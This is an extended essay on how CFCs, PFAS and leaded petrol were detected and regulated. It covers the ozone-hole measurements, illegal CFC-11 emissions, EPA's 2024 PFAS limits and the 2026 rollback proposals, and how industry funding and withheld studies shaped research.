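NASA's satellite maps confirmed that the loss covered the whole continent but did not show what caused it. Some scientists thought that winds were carrying ozone-poor air up from below. Others suspected natural chemistry that varied with the solar cycle, although the Halley record covered more than one cycle and showed no earlier drop. Still others suggested that a colder stratosphere had caused the loss, but researchers soon found that the extra cold came after it. Ozone warms the air by absorbing sunlight, so with less ozone the air warmed more slowly in spring.

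If chlorine was responsible for the ozone loss, the air there should have contained large amounts of chlorine monoxide (ClO), the molecule that forms when a chlorine atom reacts with ozone. In 1986 an expedition led by Susan Solomon pointed instruments upwards from McMurdo station and detected high levels of ClO at the altitudes where ozone was disappearing. The following year a high-flying NASA aircraft, the ER-2, flew from Punta Arenas in Chile into the vortex with instruments to measure both ClO and ozone.

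On 23 August 1987, instruments on the ER-2 measured ClO in the vortex at parts-per-billion levels. Ozone was about the same inside the vortex as outside, and the sun had returned to the Antarctic stratosphere only a few days before. By 16 September, ClO was still at those levels and about two thirds of the ozone had gone. As the plane crossed the ragged edge of the vortex, ozone fell wherever ClO rose.

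The September flight alone would have been inconclusive, because air inside the vortex could differ from air outside in many ways unrelated to chlorine. But the August flight had found the same contrast in ClO before the ozone disappeared. The two flights, made just as sunlight was starting the reaction, gave the before-and-after comparison that the Halley graph lacked.

The chemistry over the pole differed somewhat from what Molina and Rowland had described. Their cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere there. Thin clouds form in this layer at around −80°C, and reactions on the cloud particles turn stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can split. Pairs of ClO molecules then combine, and sunlight breaks up the product, freeing the chlorine again. Molina and Rowland had acknowledged in 1974 that they considered only reactions between gases, because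 almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. They were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but their model could not have predicted where most of the early damage would occur or how quickly.

Losses over populated countries were much smaller, and statisticians at first missed them in the data. In 1985 several analyses of northern stations found no significant change. Rowland and Neil Harris then re-examined the record from Arosa in Switzerland, which began in 1931. They analysed each calendar month separately because ozone varies much more from year to year in late winter than in late summer. Several autumn and winter months had significantly less ozone after 1970. A larger panel compared 1976–86 with 1965–75, using 11-year periods so that the solar cycle would affect both equally. All 18 northern stations with long enough records had less winter ozone in the later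 period.

Even then, nobody had measured the harm to people. Rowland notes that no accurate records of ultraviolet light at ground level went back several decades, so scientists had to infer the past increase from the fall in ozone. Newer instruments supported this inference at the South Pole in 1991–92, when a 50% fall in ozone came with a 150% rise in UV-B, the band of ultraviolet light that most concerns biologists. Scientists still have to use models to estimate the effect on skin cancer, because doctors cannot tell which tumours a thinner ozone layer caused. UKRI cites a UN estimate that by 2030 the world would have had 14% more skin cancer cases without the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that led to the phase-out of CFCs.

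### CFC-11 after the ban

The treaty banned production of CFC-11 worldwide from 2010, and researchers kept measuring how much was in the atmosphere. They can estimate how much is still being emitted by comparing how fast the total falls with how fast sunlight destroys the gas. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas with a 50-year lifetime. Sunlight should destroy about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the other 60,000. An extra 10,000 tonnes of emissions would change the total by only 0.2% in a year, so the measurements have to be very precise.

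In 2017 scientists noticed that CFC-11 levels were falling more slowly than expected. *How one Nature paper in 1985 led to the discovery* reports that the finding appeared in *Nature* in May 2018 and that the most likely explanation was illegal production somewhere in eastern Asia. The Bristol Cable's *The chemistry detectives tracking down illegal emissions* says emissions rose by about 25% between 2014 and 2016.

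Remote stations could show that someone was releasing CFC-11, but not where. Air mixes before it reaches them, which lets a few stations represent the whole atmosphere but makes the source hard to trace. Researchers needed a station close enough to catch polluted air before it spread. Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues combined readings from one in South Korea with past weather data to work out where the air had come from. In 2019 they reported an extra 7,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year from eastern China since 2013, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators reported that 85% of the Chinese manufacturers they spoke to confirmed using CFC-11, which goes into insulating foam.

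Chinese authorities closed factories and seized stocks. By early 2021 the same researchers had reported that emissions from eastern China had dropped by about 10,000 tonnes a year. The rise began in 2013 and was detected about four years later, in 2017. The original CFCs had been in use for about four decades, from the 1930s to 1970, before Lovelock found them over Ireland.

But luck played a part, because the Korean station would have missed the factories had they been a little further west. The Bristol Cable reports that fewer than 20 stations in the world can detect CFCs and estimate emissions from the few hundred kilometres around them. Eastern China accounted for only about half of the global rise, and the source of the rest remains unknown. Rigby says there is almost no such monitoring in India, Africa or South America. Satellites can increasingly fill such gaps for methane and carbon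 dioxide, but not for CFCs, which are too scarce.

The ozone layer is slowly recovering. NASA and NOAA ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, but one small hole is weak evidence of recovery, because a warmer or less stable polar vortex in a given year also reduces ozone loss. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Data from a single station cannot narrow the date much. In 2020 the British Antarctic Survey extended the trend in its own lowest readings to estimate the final year of the hole, and got 2070 using a straight line and 2035 using a curve.

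The Halley record now depends partly on other instruments. The British Antarctic Survey used satellite data to fill gaps in 2016 and 2017, because the two sets of measurements agreed well in other years. Shanklin has also tested an automated ozone instrument there for use in winters when nobody stays at the station.

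## Whether regulation waited for the instrument

Waiting for an instrument does not explain when the United States regulated CFCs or PFAS. It banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone published evidence of the ozone hole. It set its first national limits on PFAS in drinking water in 2024, 23 years after chemists published a reliable test for the same compounds in blood.

The table gives the main dates for the three substances. The numbers in brackets are years since first commercial use.

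| | Leaded petrol | PFAS | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1923 | 1956 (Scotchgard) | 1931 |
| First detection in ordinary people or air | by the 1930s (about 10) | 1968 (12) | 1970 (39) |
| Clean or specific measurement | 1965 (42) | 2001 (45) | 1970 (39) |
| Regular monitoring of a population or the atmosphere | 1976 (53) | 1999 (43) | 1978 (47) |
| First measured damage | 1979, children's IQ (56) | no agreed date | 1985, Antarctic ozone (54) |
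| Early legal limit | 1973, US petrol (50) | 2006, EU restriction on PFOS (50) | 1978, US spray cans (47) |
| Later legal limit | 1996, US ban for road vehicles (73) | 2024, US drinking water (68) | 1987, Montreal Protocol (56) |

### How the choice of dates changes the lag

The early limits came 47 to 50 years after first sale, but that narrow range depends on which limits the table includes. New York City banned leaded petrol in 1924, after the deaths at Bayway, and lifted the ban a few years later. Including it would cut the lag from 50 years to one. But the city was responding to poisonings that anyone could count, so its ban is weak evidence of how governments respond to diffuse harm.

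For PFAS, the lag from first use to first limit could be anything from 50 to 79 years, depending on the dates chosen. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, in *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution*, date widespread use to the 1950s and the first European restriction on PFOS to 2006. The lag is 50 years if it runs from the launch of Scotchgard in 1956 to that restriction. Starting in 1950 adds six years. Ending with the American water limits of 2024 adds 18, and ending in 2029, when water suppliers must meet them, adds another five.

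The date of the first specific measurement depends on who had to know about it. A specific test for PFOS in blood took 45 years to appear in print, but 3M took only 19 to match the compound in blood to its own product.

The lag before regulation is much shorter when counted from the first clean or specific measurement of the substance. It is eight years for both leaded petrol and CFCs, and for PFAS it is five years in Europe and 23 in the United States. Regulators limited lead and CFCs after scientists had measured the substances but before anyone had measured the damage, so the lag counted from the first measurement of damage is negative. The United States limited lead in petrol six years before Needleman's study of children's teeth, and CFCs in spray cans seven years before the Halley paper.

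### Limits that came before evidence of damage

American regulators banned CFCs in spray cans before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. They had Molina and Rowland's prediction of that loss and early measurements that supported it. Spray cans were also easy to regulate, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pumps at little cost, and many customers had already stopped buying CFC sprays. The ban did not cover refrigerators and insulating foam, which were harder to change.

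Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day that NASA's aircraft recorded ozone falling wherever chlorine monoxide rose. The negotiators knew about the ozone hole but didn't yet have the best evidence of its cause. The treaty only required governments to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They tightened it after scientists had used the measurements to tie the losses to chlorine, agreeing in 1990 to phase out the gases completely and in 1992 to bring the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

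Regulation of lead in petrol followed a similar course, but it began with the need to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars, and manufacturers planned to achieve them with converters. Lead coats the metal in a converter and stops it working. In January 1973 the EPA therefore required larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974, a rule that did not depend on evidence that lead harmed people.

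In December 1973 the EPA issued a separate rule on health grounds, limiting the average amount of lead in all petrol. Makers of lead additives sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule, deciding that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without proving that harm had occurred.

These rules changed what researchers could measure. The amount of lead in petrol halved during the national survey of 1976–80, largely because new cars needed unleaded fuel to protect their catalytic converters. This gave researchers the variation in exposure they needed to link blood lead to petrol.

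The survey then influenced the next rule. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered loosening the lead limits, and the survey results became some of the strongest evidence against this. In 1985 EPA instead cut the lead permitted in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1, effective from January 1986. By the time the ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, little leaded petrol was still on sale.

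None of these rules depended on a laboratory detecting trace amounts of a substance. A refiner can calculate the average lead content of its petrol from the amounts of additive used and petrol made. The Montreal Protocol mostly relies on national accounts, in which a country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports. Measuring the air became essential later, when illegal CFC-11 was missing from every country's accounts.

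### How PFAS reached the statute book

Water suppliers keep no such accounts for PFAS. The compounds reach rivers and wells from factories, firefighting foam and waste, and a supplier can only find out whether its water contains them by testing it. A legal limit on PFAS in water therefore needs a test that ordinary laboratories can run.

Regulators also started late because companies withheld what they knew. American law required manufacturers to report evidence of substantial risk, but 3M did not tell EPA until 1998 that PFOS was widespread in blood. Dosunmu and colleagues report that 3M later paid $1.5 million to settle alleged reporting violations, without admitting or denying them. In 2000, about three years after Kris Hansen began finding PFOS in blood-bank samples, the company announced that it would stop making the chemical. Her measurements may have contributed to that decision, which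 came 24 years before the American water limit.

The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* (2026) sets out the steps by which a contaminant acquires a limit under the Safe Drinking Water Act:

1. EPA lists it as a candidate. It listed PFOA and PFOS in 2009.
2. EPA finds out how common it is. The agency can order suppliers to test for up to 30 unregulated contaminants at a time. All suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, and a representative sample of smaller ones, tested for six PFAS between 2013 and 2015.
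3. EPA decides whether to regulate it. The agency has to find that the contaminant may harm health, that it occurs often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and that a rule offers a meaningful chance of reducing the risk. It made a final decision on PFOA and PFOS in 2021.
4. EPA proposes a limit and then issues a final rule. It did so in March 2023 and April 2024.

The lack of an instrument cannot explain most of those 15 years, since EPA published a validated method for measuring PFAS in water in 2009. The longest gap is the six years between the end of the first survey and the decision to regulate. The Act gives EPA two years to propose a limit once it has decided to regulate, but sets no deadline for making the decision final.

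The available method did affect what the first survey found. The 2009 method could detect much lower concentrations, but suppliers only had to report PFOS at 40 ng/L or more and PFOA at 20 ng/L or more, because EPA sets reporting levels that laboratories across the country can meet. A supplier with 30 ng/L of PFOS in its water, more than seven times the later limit, would have reported none. The next survey, in 2023–25, lowered the reporting level for both compounds to 4 ng/L.

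### A limit set at the quantitation limit

EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) sets a health goal of zero for both PFOA and PFOS, but this goal is not enforceable. The enforceable limit for each is 4.0 ng/L, or four parts per trillion.

EPA's goal of zero PFOA and PFOS in drinking water rests on an assumption about low doses, not on a study of people who drank almost no PFAS. EPA classed both compounds as likely to cause cancer in humans and found no evidence of a dose below which the risk disappears. In such cases it assumes that the risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls, so only a dose of zero has no risk.

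The Act then requires a limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. EPA found that suppliers could remove both compounds to 4 ng/L or lower with existing treatment, such as activated carbon, and judged the cost reasonable for large suppliers. Measurement was the constraint, so the agency set the limit at the lowest concentration that laboratories could reliably quantify.

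To find that level, EPA first estimated the lowest concentration that each laboratory in a trial could measure with 99% confidence of getting a result between 50% and 150% of the true value. If a laboratory's limit is 4 ng/L, a sample that contains 4 ng/L should give a reading between 2 and 6 ng/L. EPA then combined these limits to estimate, with 95% confidence, a level that at least 75% of laboratories could reach.

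Some laboratories can report lower levels. Of the 53 that applied to take part in the 2023–25 survey, 47 confirmed that they could report results at 2 ng/L or less with one of the approved methods. EPA considers such results useful for screening but not enough to support a limit of 2 ng/L. It maintains that nobody has shown that 75% of laboratories nationwide could quantify lower levels reliably. The 75% requirement is a policy choice. EPA could have accepted a smaller share and set a lower limit, but then fewer laboratories would have been able to test the country's water.

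The quantitation limit also affects which suppliers break the law. Suppliers average their results over a year, counting any result below 4 ng/L as zero. If a supplier's four quarterly results for PFOS are 15, 3.9, 3.9 and 3.9 ng/L, the true average is about 6.7, well over the legal limit. The legal average is 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75, so the supplier complies. A supplier could also deliver water with 3.9 ng/L every day and have a legal average of zero. EPA defends the rule by arguing that costly decisions should not depend on imprecise readings.

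EPA had done this before, setting the limits for benzene, vinyl chloride and three other solvents or industrial chemicals at their quantitation limits in 1987, and later doing the same for dioxin and PCBs. When the health goal is high enough to measure, the agency generally sets the limit at the goal. The 2024 rule does this for three other PFAS (PFHxS, PFNA and GenX), each with a limit of 10 ng/L.

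EPA also left harms it could not quantify out of its main cost calculation. It put the rule's quantified benefits at $1,549.40 million a year and its costs at $1,548.64 million, a difference of less than a million dollars. The benefits include an estimated 9,614 fewer deaths over the following decades. They do not include preventing damage to the immune and hormone systems, which EPA considered real but could not quantify. The Act lets EPA consider such benefits, but the agency has to argue for them in words against costs stated in dollars.

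### The 2026 proposals

In May, EPA (2026) proposed to withdraw the limits on PFHxS, PFNA and GenX, along with a separate limit on mixtures of those three and PFBS. The mixture limit is a hazard index of 1. A supplier calculates the index by dividing the concentration of each compound by the level EPA considers safe for it and adding the results. Water with 8 ng/L of PFHxS and 8 ng/L of PFNA meets both individual limits of 10, but its index is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which EPA rounds to 2. This exceeds the mixture limit. Withdrawing that limit would leave no federal rule against such water.

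EPA gives a procedural reason for the withdrawal. In 2023 it proposed the decision to regulate these compounds and the limits on them at the same time, and it now argues that the Act required it to finalize the decision before or at the same time as proposing the limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency has not changed its findings about the compounds' health effects or how common they are. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, says the agency misreads the law and the withdrawal is illegal.

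The other proposal would keep the 4 ng/L limits for PFOA and PFOS but let suppliers apply for a two-year extension, until 2031, to meet them. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) argues that many suppliers need the time to test their water, raise money and build treatment plants. Suppliers with more than 12 ng/L would have to take interim measures, such as offering filter jugs or controlling pollution at its source.

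Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* that neither proposal was final on 21 November 2026. The 2024 limits therefore remained law, with compliance due in 2029. Water suppliers and industry have also challenged the limits in court, and that case is unresolved. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that in January 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington refused EPA's request to strike down the four disputed standards without a full hearing. The court heard arguments on the whole case on 18 September.

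A 2023 ruling by the same court may make withdrawal difficult. The court held that EPA could not withdraw a final decision to regulate perchlorate, another water contaminant, even though the agency had new data. It has not yet decided whether EPA could withdraw such a decision because of a procedural mistake.

EPA's shortcut also provides a rare test of what waiting for better data would have gained. When EPA proposed the limits in 2023, the more sensitive national survey had barely begun, so it used older data and state records to estimate that about 4,300 suppliers would have to act. With a quarter of the new results in hand, it raised the estimate to about 5,100 for the final rule. The estimate from the nearly complete survey was about 5,300. Waiting two more years would have raised the final rule's estimate by about 4%, although the mix of large and small suppliers may have shifted more.

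### Whether asking for better data delays action

Ralph Nader feared that ever finer measurement would become a permanent excuse for inaction. Boyd (2024), in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, makes a detailed version of that argument about risk assessment, the procedure American agencies use to estimate how much harm a substance does. In 1983 a National Research Council report, known as the Red Book after its cover, divided the procedure into four steps:

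1. Find out whether the substance can cause harm.
2. Work out how the harm changes with the dose.
3. Estimate how much of it people take in.
4. Combine these into an estimate of the risk.

Most of the disputes are over questions that experiments cannot settle. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives tumours to 10% of rats, and people take in 0.1 units. If risk falls in a straight line to zero with dose, the risk to people is 0.01%, or 100 extra cases per million. If doses below 1 unit are safe, the risk is zero. An experiment with 10,000 rats at the lower dose would produce about one extra tumour under the first assumption and none under the second, a difference too small to show which is right.

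The Red Book recommended that agencies write guidelines for such gaps, including which assumption to use when the data are inconclusive. These default assumptions let an agency reach a decision, but an affected company can always argue that its own chemical is an exception and ask for more research. With PFAS, for example, some critics argued that PFOA and PFOS cause liver tumours in rats through a mechanism that is not relevant to people. EPA replied that several mechanisms were plausible, including some that could operate in humans, and it kept its assumption that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose.

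PFAS got through this stage, but other chemicals have taken far longer. Boyd reports that EPA's reassessment of the cancer risk from dioxin has lasted more than thirty years and produced estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. After evidence emerged that the pesticide chlorpyrifos harmed developing brains, the agency took more than a decade to regulate it, and did so only after repeated court orders. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences described the process as "bogged down".

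Boyd goes further and argues that quantitative risk assessment has served mainly to restrain agencies rather than to inform them. The delays are strong evidence that the procedure can obstruct regulation, but they do not show that this was its main function, since some of these questions are hard to answer. His argument is strongest for disputes about risk at very low doses, where researchers may never agree on an answer. It applies less well to testing water supplies, which produced a usable national figure in three years.

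Defenders of measurement reply that laws go wrong when they are based on too little of it. Their usual example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, in which Congress barred food additives that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because rats that ate very large amounts developed bladder tumours. Congress suspended the ban, and scientists later traced the tumours to a process in rats that does not occur in people. In 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens.

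The clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food. As laboratories learned to detect smaller residues, it applied to more products, even though nobody had learned anything new about the danger. The National Research Council warned in 1987 that refusing new pesticides with tiny cancer risks could keep older and more dangerous ones in use. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996.

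The Delaney Clause misfired because evidence of a hazard was enough to trigger it, however small the risk at the doses people ate. EPA also starts from a goal of zero for PFOA, but it has to consider feasibility and cost before setting an enforceable limit. Even if laboratories learn to quantify 1 ng/L, the legal limit will stay at 4 ng/L until EPA formally changes it.

Replacement chemicals are a harder case because both sides can cite them as evidence. Manufacturers replaced some CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap heat, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. After 3M gave up PFOS and other companies phased out PFOA, the industry brought in PFAS with shorter carbon chains. Dosunmu and colleagues write that many of these tend to be less toxic and build up less in the body, but that they also persist and spread through the environment. Manufacturers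 often need larger quantities of them to get the same effect.

People who want more measurement can argue that regulators should have tested the substitutes before companies adopted them. The same history can also support faster action, on the argument that testing one compound at a time caused the problem because each restriction left thousands of untested related compounds on the market. The European Union restricted PFOS in 2006 and then spent years addressing other PFAS one at a time. In 2023 five countries proposed restricting about 10,000 of them as a group, largely because they persist in the environment.

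Regulators can restrict PFAS as a group without a toxicity study or a separate exposure survey for every compound, but they have to decide which uses to keep, since some medical devices would be hard to make without them. The revised European proposal of August 2025 sets out alternatives to a full ban, including temporary exemptions and continued use under controlled conditions.

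## Who paid for detection, and what the money changed

For about forty years, the lead industry funded most American research on whether leaded petrol was harmful. Its money produced real measurements, but it also gave the industry a say in which questions researchers studied.

### Kehoe's rule

General Motors (GM) had already contracted the US Bureau of Mines, before the deaths at Bayway, to expose animals to exhaust from leaded petrol. Kovarik says the contract gave GM control over the results and when they were released. The bureau published on 31 October 1924, while the deaths were front-page news, and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton and other critics objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had turned down GM's offer to study the additive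 because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe attended as a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Nriagu quotes his promise that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, the company would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment". But he opposed discarding such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". A New York hospital doctor proposed that the company instead withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

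Kehoe's rule required evidence of a hazard, which nobody could produce without a study, and the companies had supplied most of the data at the conference. The delegates asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts to investigate and specified that the money should come "exclusively out of public funds".

The experts had about seven months. They examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities, and found "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious diseases, and urged the government to continue the investigation.

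Even this publicly funded committee relied on company data to estimate how much lead people would breathe. Ethyl's laboratory had concluded that 70% of the lead in petrol stayed in the engine and another 15% ended up in the oil, which left 15% for the exhaust. Reid Hunt of Harvard, a committee member, used these figures to make a very tentative estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Kehoe's own later averages for American cities were 60 to 260 times higher. The exhaust figure explains only part of the gap, because Hunt's estimate would have been only 0.13 even if he had assumed that all the lead left the engine. Growth in traffic may explain much of the rest.

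Kehoe advised that the industry should fund further studies, since the committee had found no immediate danger. The Public Health Service took his advice and did not pay for the follow-up. The industry built and equipped a laboratory for him at the University of Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. In a letter to the university's president, Kehoe called the laboratory "the only source of new information" on safety standards for lead.

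Because one group did most of the research, few people could catch its mistakes. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate subcommittee that the amount of lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War. Needleman points out that the earlier samples included more industrial sites, which may account for the whole decline. Clair Patterson told the same subcommittee that figures from the National Air Sampling Network, which Kehoe did not run, showed lead in Cincinnati's air rising.

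Defenders of leaded petrol were still using a version of Kehoe's rule in 1975. In a statement that Nriagu quotes, J. F. Cole argued that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe. He admitted that nobody knew what lead did where adequate measurement techniques were lacking, but he considered this a reason for more research and "not a reason for stringent restrictions".

Cole was right that absolute safety is impossible to prove, and a government that demanded it would have to ban almost everything. But his argument makes restrictions depend on research, and for decades the main funder of that research was an industry that stood to lose from evidence of harm. Under Kehoe's rule, if leaded petrol was harmful, people would go on breathing lead until somebody proved it. Nriagu estimates that Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985.

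### Money meant for something else

The instruments that eventually detected all three pollutants came from research on other subjects. Patterson learned about mass spectrometers during the war at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States used giant versions to separate uranium for the atomic bomb. In his oral history, *Clair C. Patterson* (1995), he describes how he and George Tilton then worked out how to date zircon, a mineral that takes in uranium but no lead when it forms. They practised on a rock of known age, so once Tilton had measured the uranium, they could calculate how much lead there should be. Patterson kept finding too much, and spent years tracing the excess to everything he used in the laboratory, and even to people's hair.

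Patterson knew the right answer in advance, so he could recognise contamination as an error. Kehoe had no such check because nobody had calculated how much lead an uncontaminated person should contain.

The funders of this work had other goals. The US Atomic Energy Commission rejected Patterson's proposal to date the Earth because it had no interest in the Earth's age. His supervisor, Harrison Brown, rewrote the proposal under his own name and got the grant. To fund later work, Brown told the commission that ordinary granite contained enough uranium to be a source of energy. Patterson remembered the claim as 10,000 tons of coal for each ton of granite, but a ton of granite contains only a few grams of uranium, equivalent to roughly ten tons of coal. Brown also persuaded a group of oil companies that lead isotopes in sediment could help them find oil, and they funded Patterson's laboratory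 for years.

PFAS detection came out of dentistry. According to Travis, the methods for measuring trace fluoride originated in concern in the 1930s about its effect on teeth. Fluoridation of drinking water then created a demand for better methods. Donald Taves, a public health officer whose main interest was fluoridation, enrolled for a doctorate in 1960 to study how bone takes up minerals.

James Lovelock froze and thawed living organisms at Britain's National Institute for Medical Research. He needed gas chromatography to study their cell membranes, and Sella recounts that he built his own detector because the existing one was too insensitive and complicated. The design drew on a device he had made to measure faint indoor air currents, which grew out of wartime research on how infections spread.

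Three cases, all of them successes, are too few to establish that unrelated research is the best way to find diffuse harms. Methods for measuring tiny amounts of a substance also have many uses, so it would be surprising if every such method had been developed to study pollution.

This pattern is to be expected for CFCs and PFAS, though. Hardly anyone suspected a problem, so no agency would have funded a search for one. Public health experts had warned about lead, however, before leaded petrol went on sale. A government could have deliberately paid for independent research, and the 1925 conference asked for it.

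The later stages of detection depended much more on dedicated funding. Needleman collected teeth to find out whether lead harmed children, Kris Hansen tested blood specifically for PFOS, and scientists flew into the Antarctic vortex to learn what was destroying the ozone. Unrelated research supplied instruments and first detections, but not national surveys or studies of injury.

### Refused and withdrawn grants

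Funders with other aims could also stop paying when they disliked the results. Oil companies funded Patterson's measurements of lead in the ocean. He found much more lead near the surface than in deep water, and calculated that leaded petrol could easily account for the difference. By his account, the companies stopped funding him after he published this, and tried to persuade the Atomic Energy Commission to do the same.

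Needleman gives a somewhat different version. After Patterson's 1965 paper on natural and contaminated lead levels, representatives of Ethyl visited him and offered research support, which Patterson took as an attempt to buy favourable results. He responded with a lecture predicting that science would shut down Ethyl's operations. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then did not renew their contracts with him, and some Caltech trustees tried to get him fired.

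In both accounts, Patterson lost oil industry money after he blamed leaded petrol. The accounts differ on what triggered the loss and which government agency was involved. Both rely on Patterson's own memory, since Needleman's source is a letter Patterson wrote in 1992 and the oral history dates from 1995. They are good evidence that he lost the money but weaker evidence of why, especially for the Public Health Service contract.

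After losing one group of funders, Patterson kept working by joining other universities' proposals. His colleagues wrote the applications and he supplied the measurements. New government programmes in polar and ocean science were paying for that kind of research. But his reputation for opposing the industry may have reduced his influence. The National Research Council set up a study of airborne lead in 1970, and although the government paid for it, the council made Kehoe a consultant and left out Patterson and three other experienced researchers who were worried about lead.

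Lovelock's application for a ship voyage to Antarctica failed because the referees did not believe he could measure gases at parts per trillion. Any new instrument faces this hazard, because referees judge what is possible by what existing instruments can do. The research council's programme manager visited Lovelock at home, saw the equipment working, and quietly found him an unfunded place on the *Shackleton*. Sella's account draws on Lovelock's own recollections. If it is accurate, the first measurements of CFCs across both hemispheres depended on one official ignoring the formal review.

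### Control over publication

A company that pays for a study can also decide whether outsiders see it. 3M, for example, did not disclose its match for the compound in human blood. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) looked for other examples in 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M. The documents date from 1961 to 2006, and a lawyer who sued DuPont obtained them through litigation. The researchers checked each document for six tactics that earlier studies had found in industries such as tobacco and pharmaceuticals.

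Researchers who examined an archive of industry documents found that DuPont and 3M mainly withheld unfavourable results. In 1961 a DuPont toxicologist reported that materials used with Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses. By 1970 an internal memo described PFOA, which DuPont called C8, as "highly toxic when inhaled". Neither finding appeared in the scientific literature at the time. The researchers found no evidence in the archive that the companies had funded favourable studies, although 3M did pay for a study published in 1996 that found no clinical liver disease in its workers.

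A company can change a result without changing any data, as DuPont did with its workers' liver tests. In 1978 its doctor found that workers near the Teflon process were nearly four times as likely as workers elsewhere to have raised liver enzymes. DuPont sent the tests to two laboratories. Their readings rose and fell together, but they used different normal ranges. DuPont chose the wider range and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a work-related health problem.

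Suppose one laboratory calls any liver test reading above 40 abnormal and the other uses 50. A worker's reading of 45 is then abnormal at the first laboratory and normal at the second. Comparing the average readings of exposed and unexposed workers would have avoided the problem, because an average does not depend on where the normal range ends.

In 1980 the companies surveyed workers about their pregnancies. Of eight births at DuPont in the period studied, two babies had birth defects that affected their eyes. About 3% of American babies have a major birth defect, so chance alone would produce two or more in a group of eight only about 2% of the time. Eight births were far too few to establish a cause, but the result was a good reason to study more. DuPont moved women away from C8 and described the move as a precaution. In 1981 it told employees that it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused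 birth defects at the company.

Gaber and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that the companies knew about the toxicity of PFAS forty years before the public health community. They are comparing different kinds of knowledge. The 1970 memo described how toxic a substance was when inhaled or swallowed, whereas the public findings of 2011 linked PFOA to particular human diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. University and company scientists had also published animal studies in the 1980s that showed liver damage. The documents are strong evidence that DuPont withheld particular results, but 39 of them from one lawyer's collection cannot show how often companies do this.

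Penalties for withholding results were small. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.45 million, including money for environmental projects, to settle the EPA's claim that it had failed to report what it knew about PFOA. DuPont was earning about $1 billion a year from products that depended on the chemical, so the settlement equaled about six days of that revenue.

DuPont had to fund the research behind the 2011 findings as part of a legal settlement with residents near its West Virginia plant. An independent group called the C8 Science Panel studied whether PFOA had made people ill. DuPont had also paid for earlier research, but this time it could not suppress the results. Personal injury claims that followed the panel's findings came to $670.7 million.

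Companies have also influenced what journals publish without funding a study. Rosner (2026), in *Manipulating science manipulating us*, describes an unsigned 1925 editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that endorsed the "complete safety" of leaded petrol. Its author, Emery Hayhurst, was an undisclosed consultant to the industry and sat on the journal's editorial committee. In 2026 *The Lancet* retracted an unsigned 1977 commentary on the safety of cosmetic talc after Rosner and a colleague showed that its author was a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson. Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over industrial pollution, so he too has a financial interest, but *The Lancet* itself decided to retract the commentary.

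### Whether sponsors get the results they want

The best evidence of how much funding usually affects results comes from medicine, where researchers have compared hundreds of studies by who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of independent studies were favourable, for example, about 76% of sponsored ones would be.

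The sponsored studies' conclusions were also less likely to match their results, with a ratio of 0.83. Flaws picked up by the usual checks of study design did not explain the difference in favourable findings, so a regulator who checks only the methods may not notice the bias. The evidence on side effects, the outcome closest to pollution, was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship mattered.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). That is a difference of 12 percentage points, although the odds ratio of 2.9 could be misread as nearly three times as many favourable trials. Companies may choose to fund trials of the products most likely to succeed, which would produce a difference even if nobody biased the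 results.

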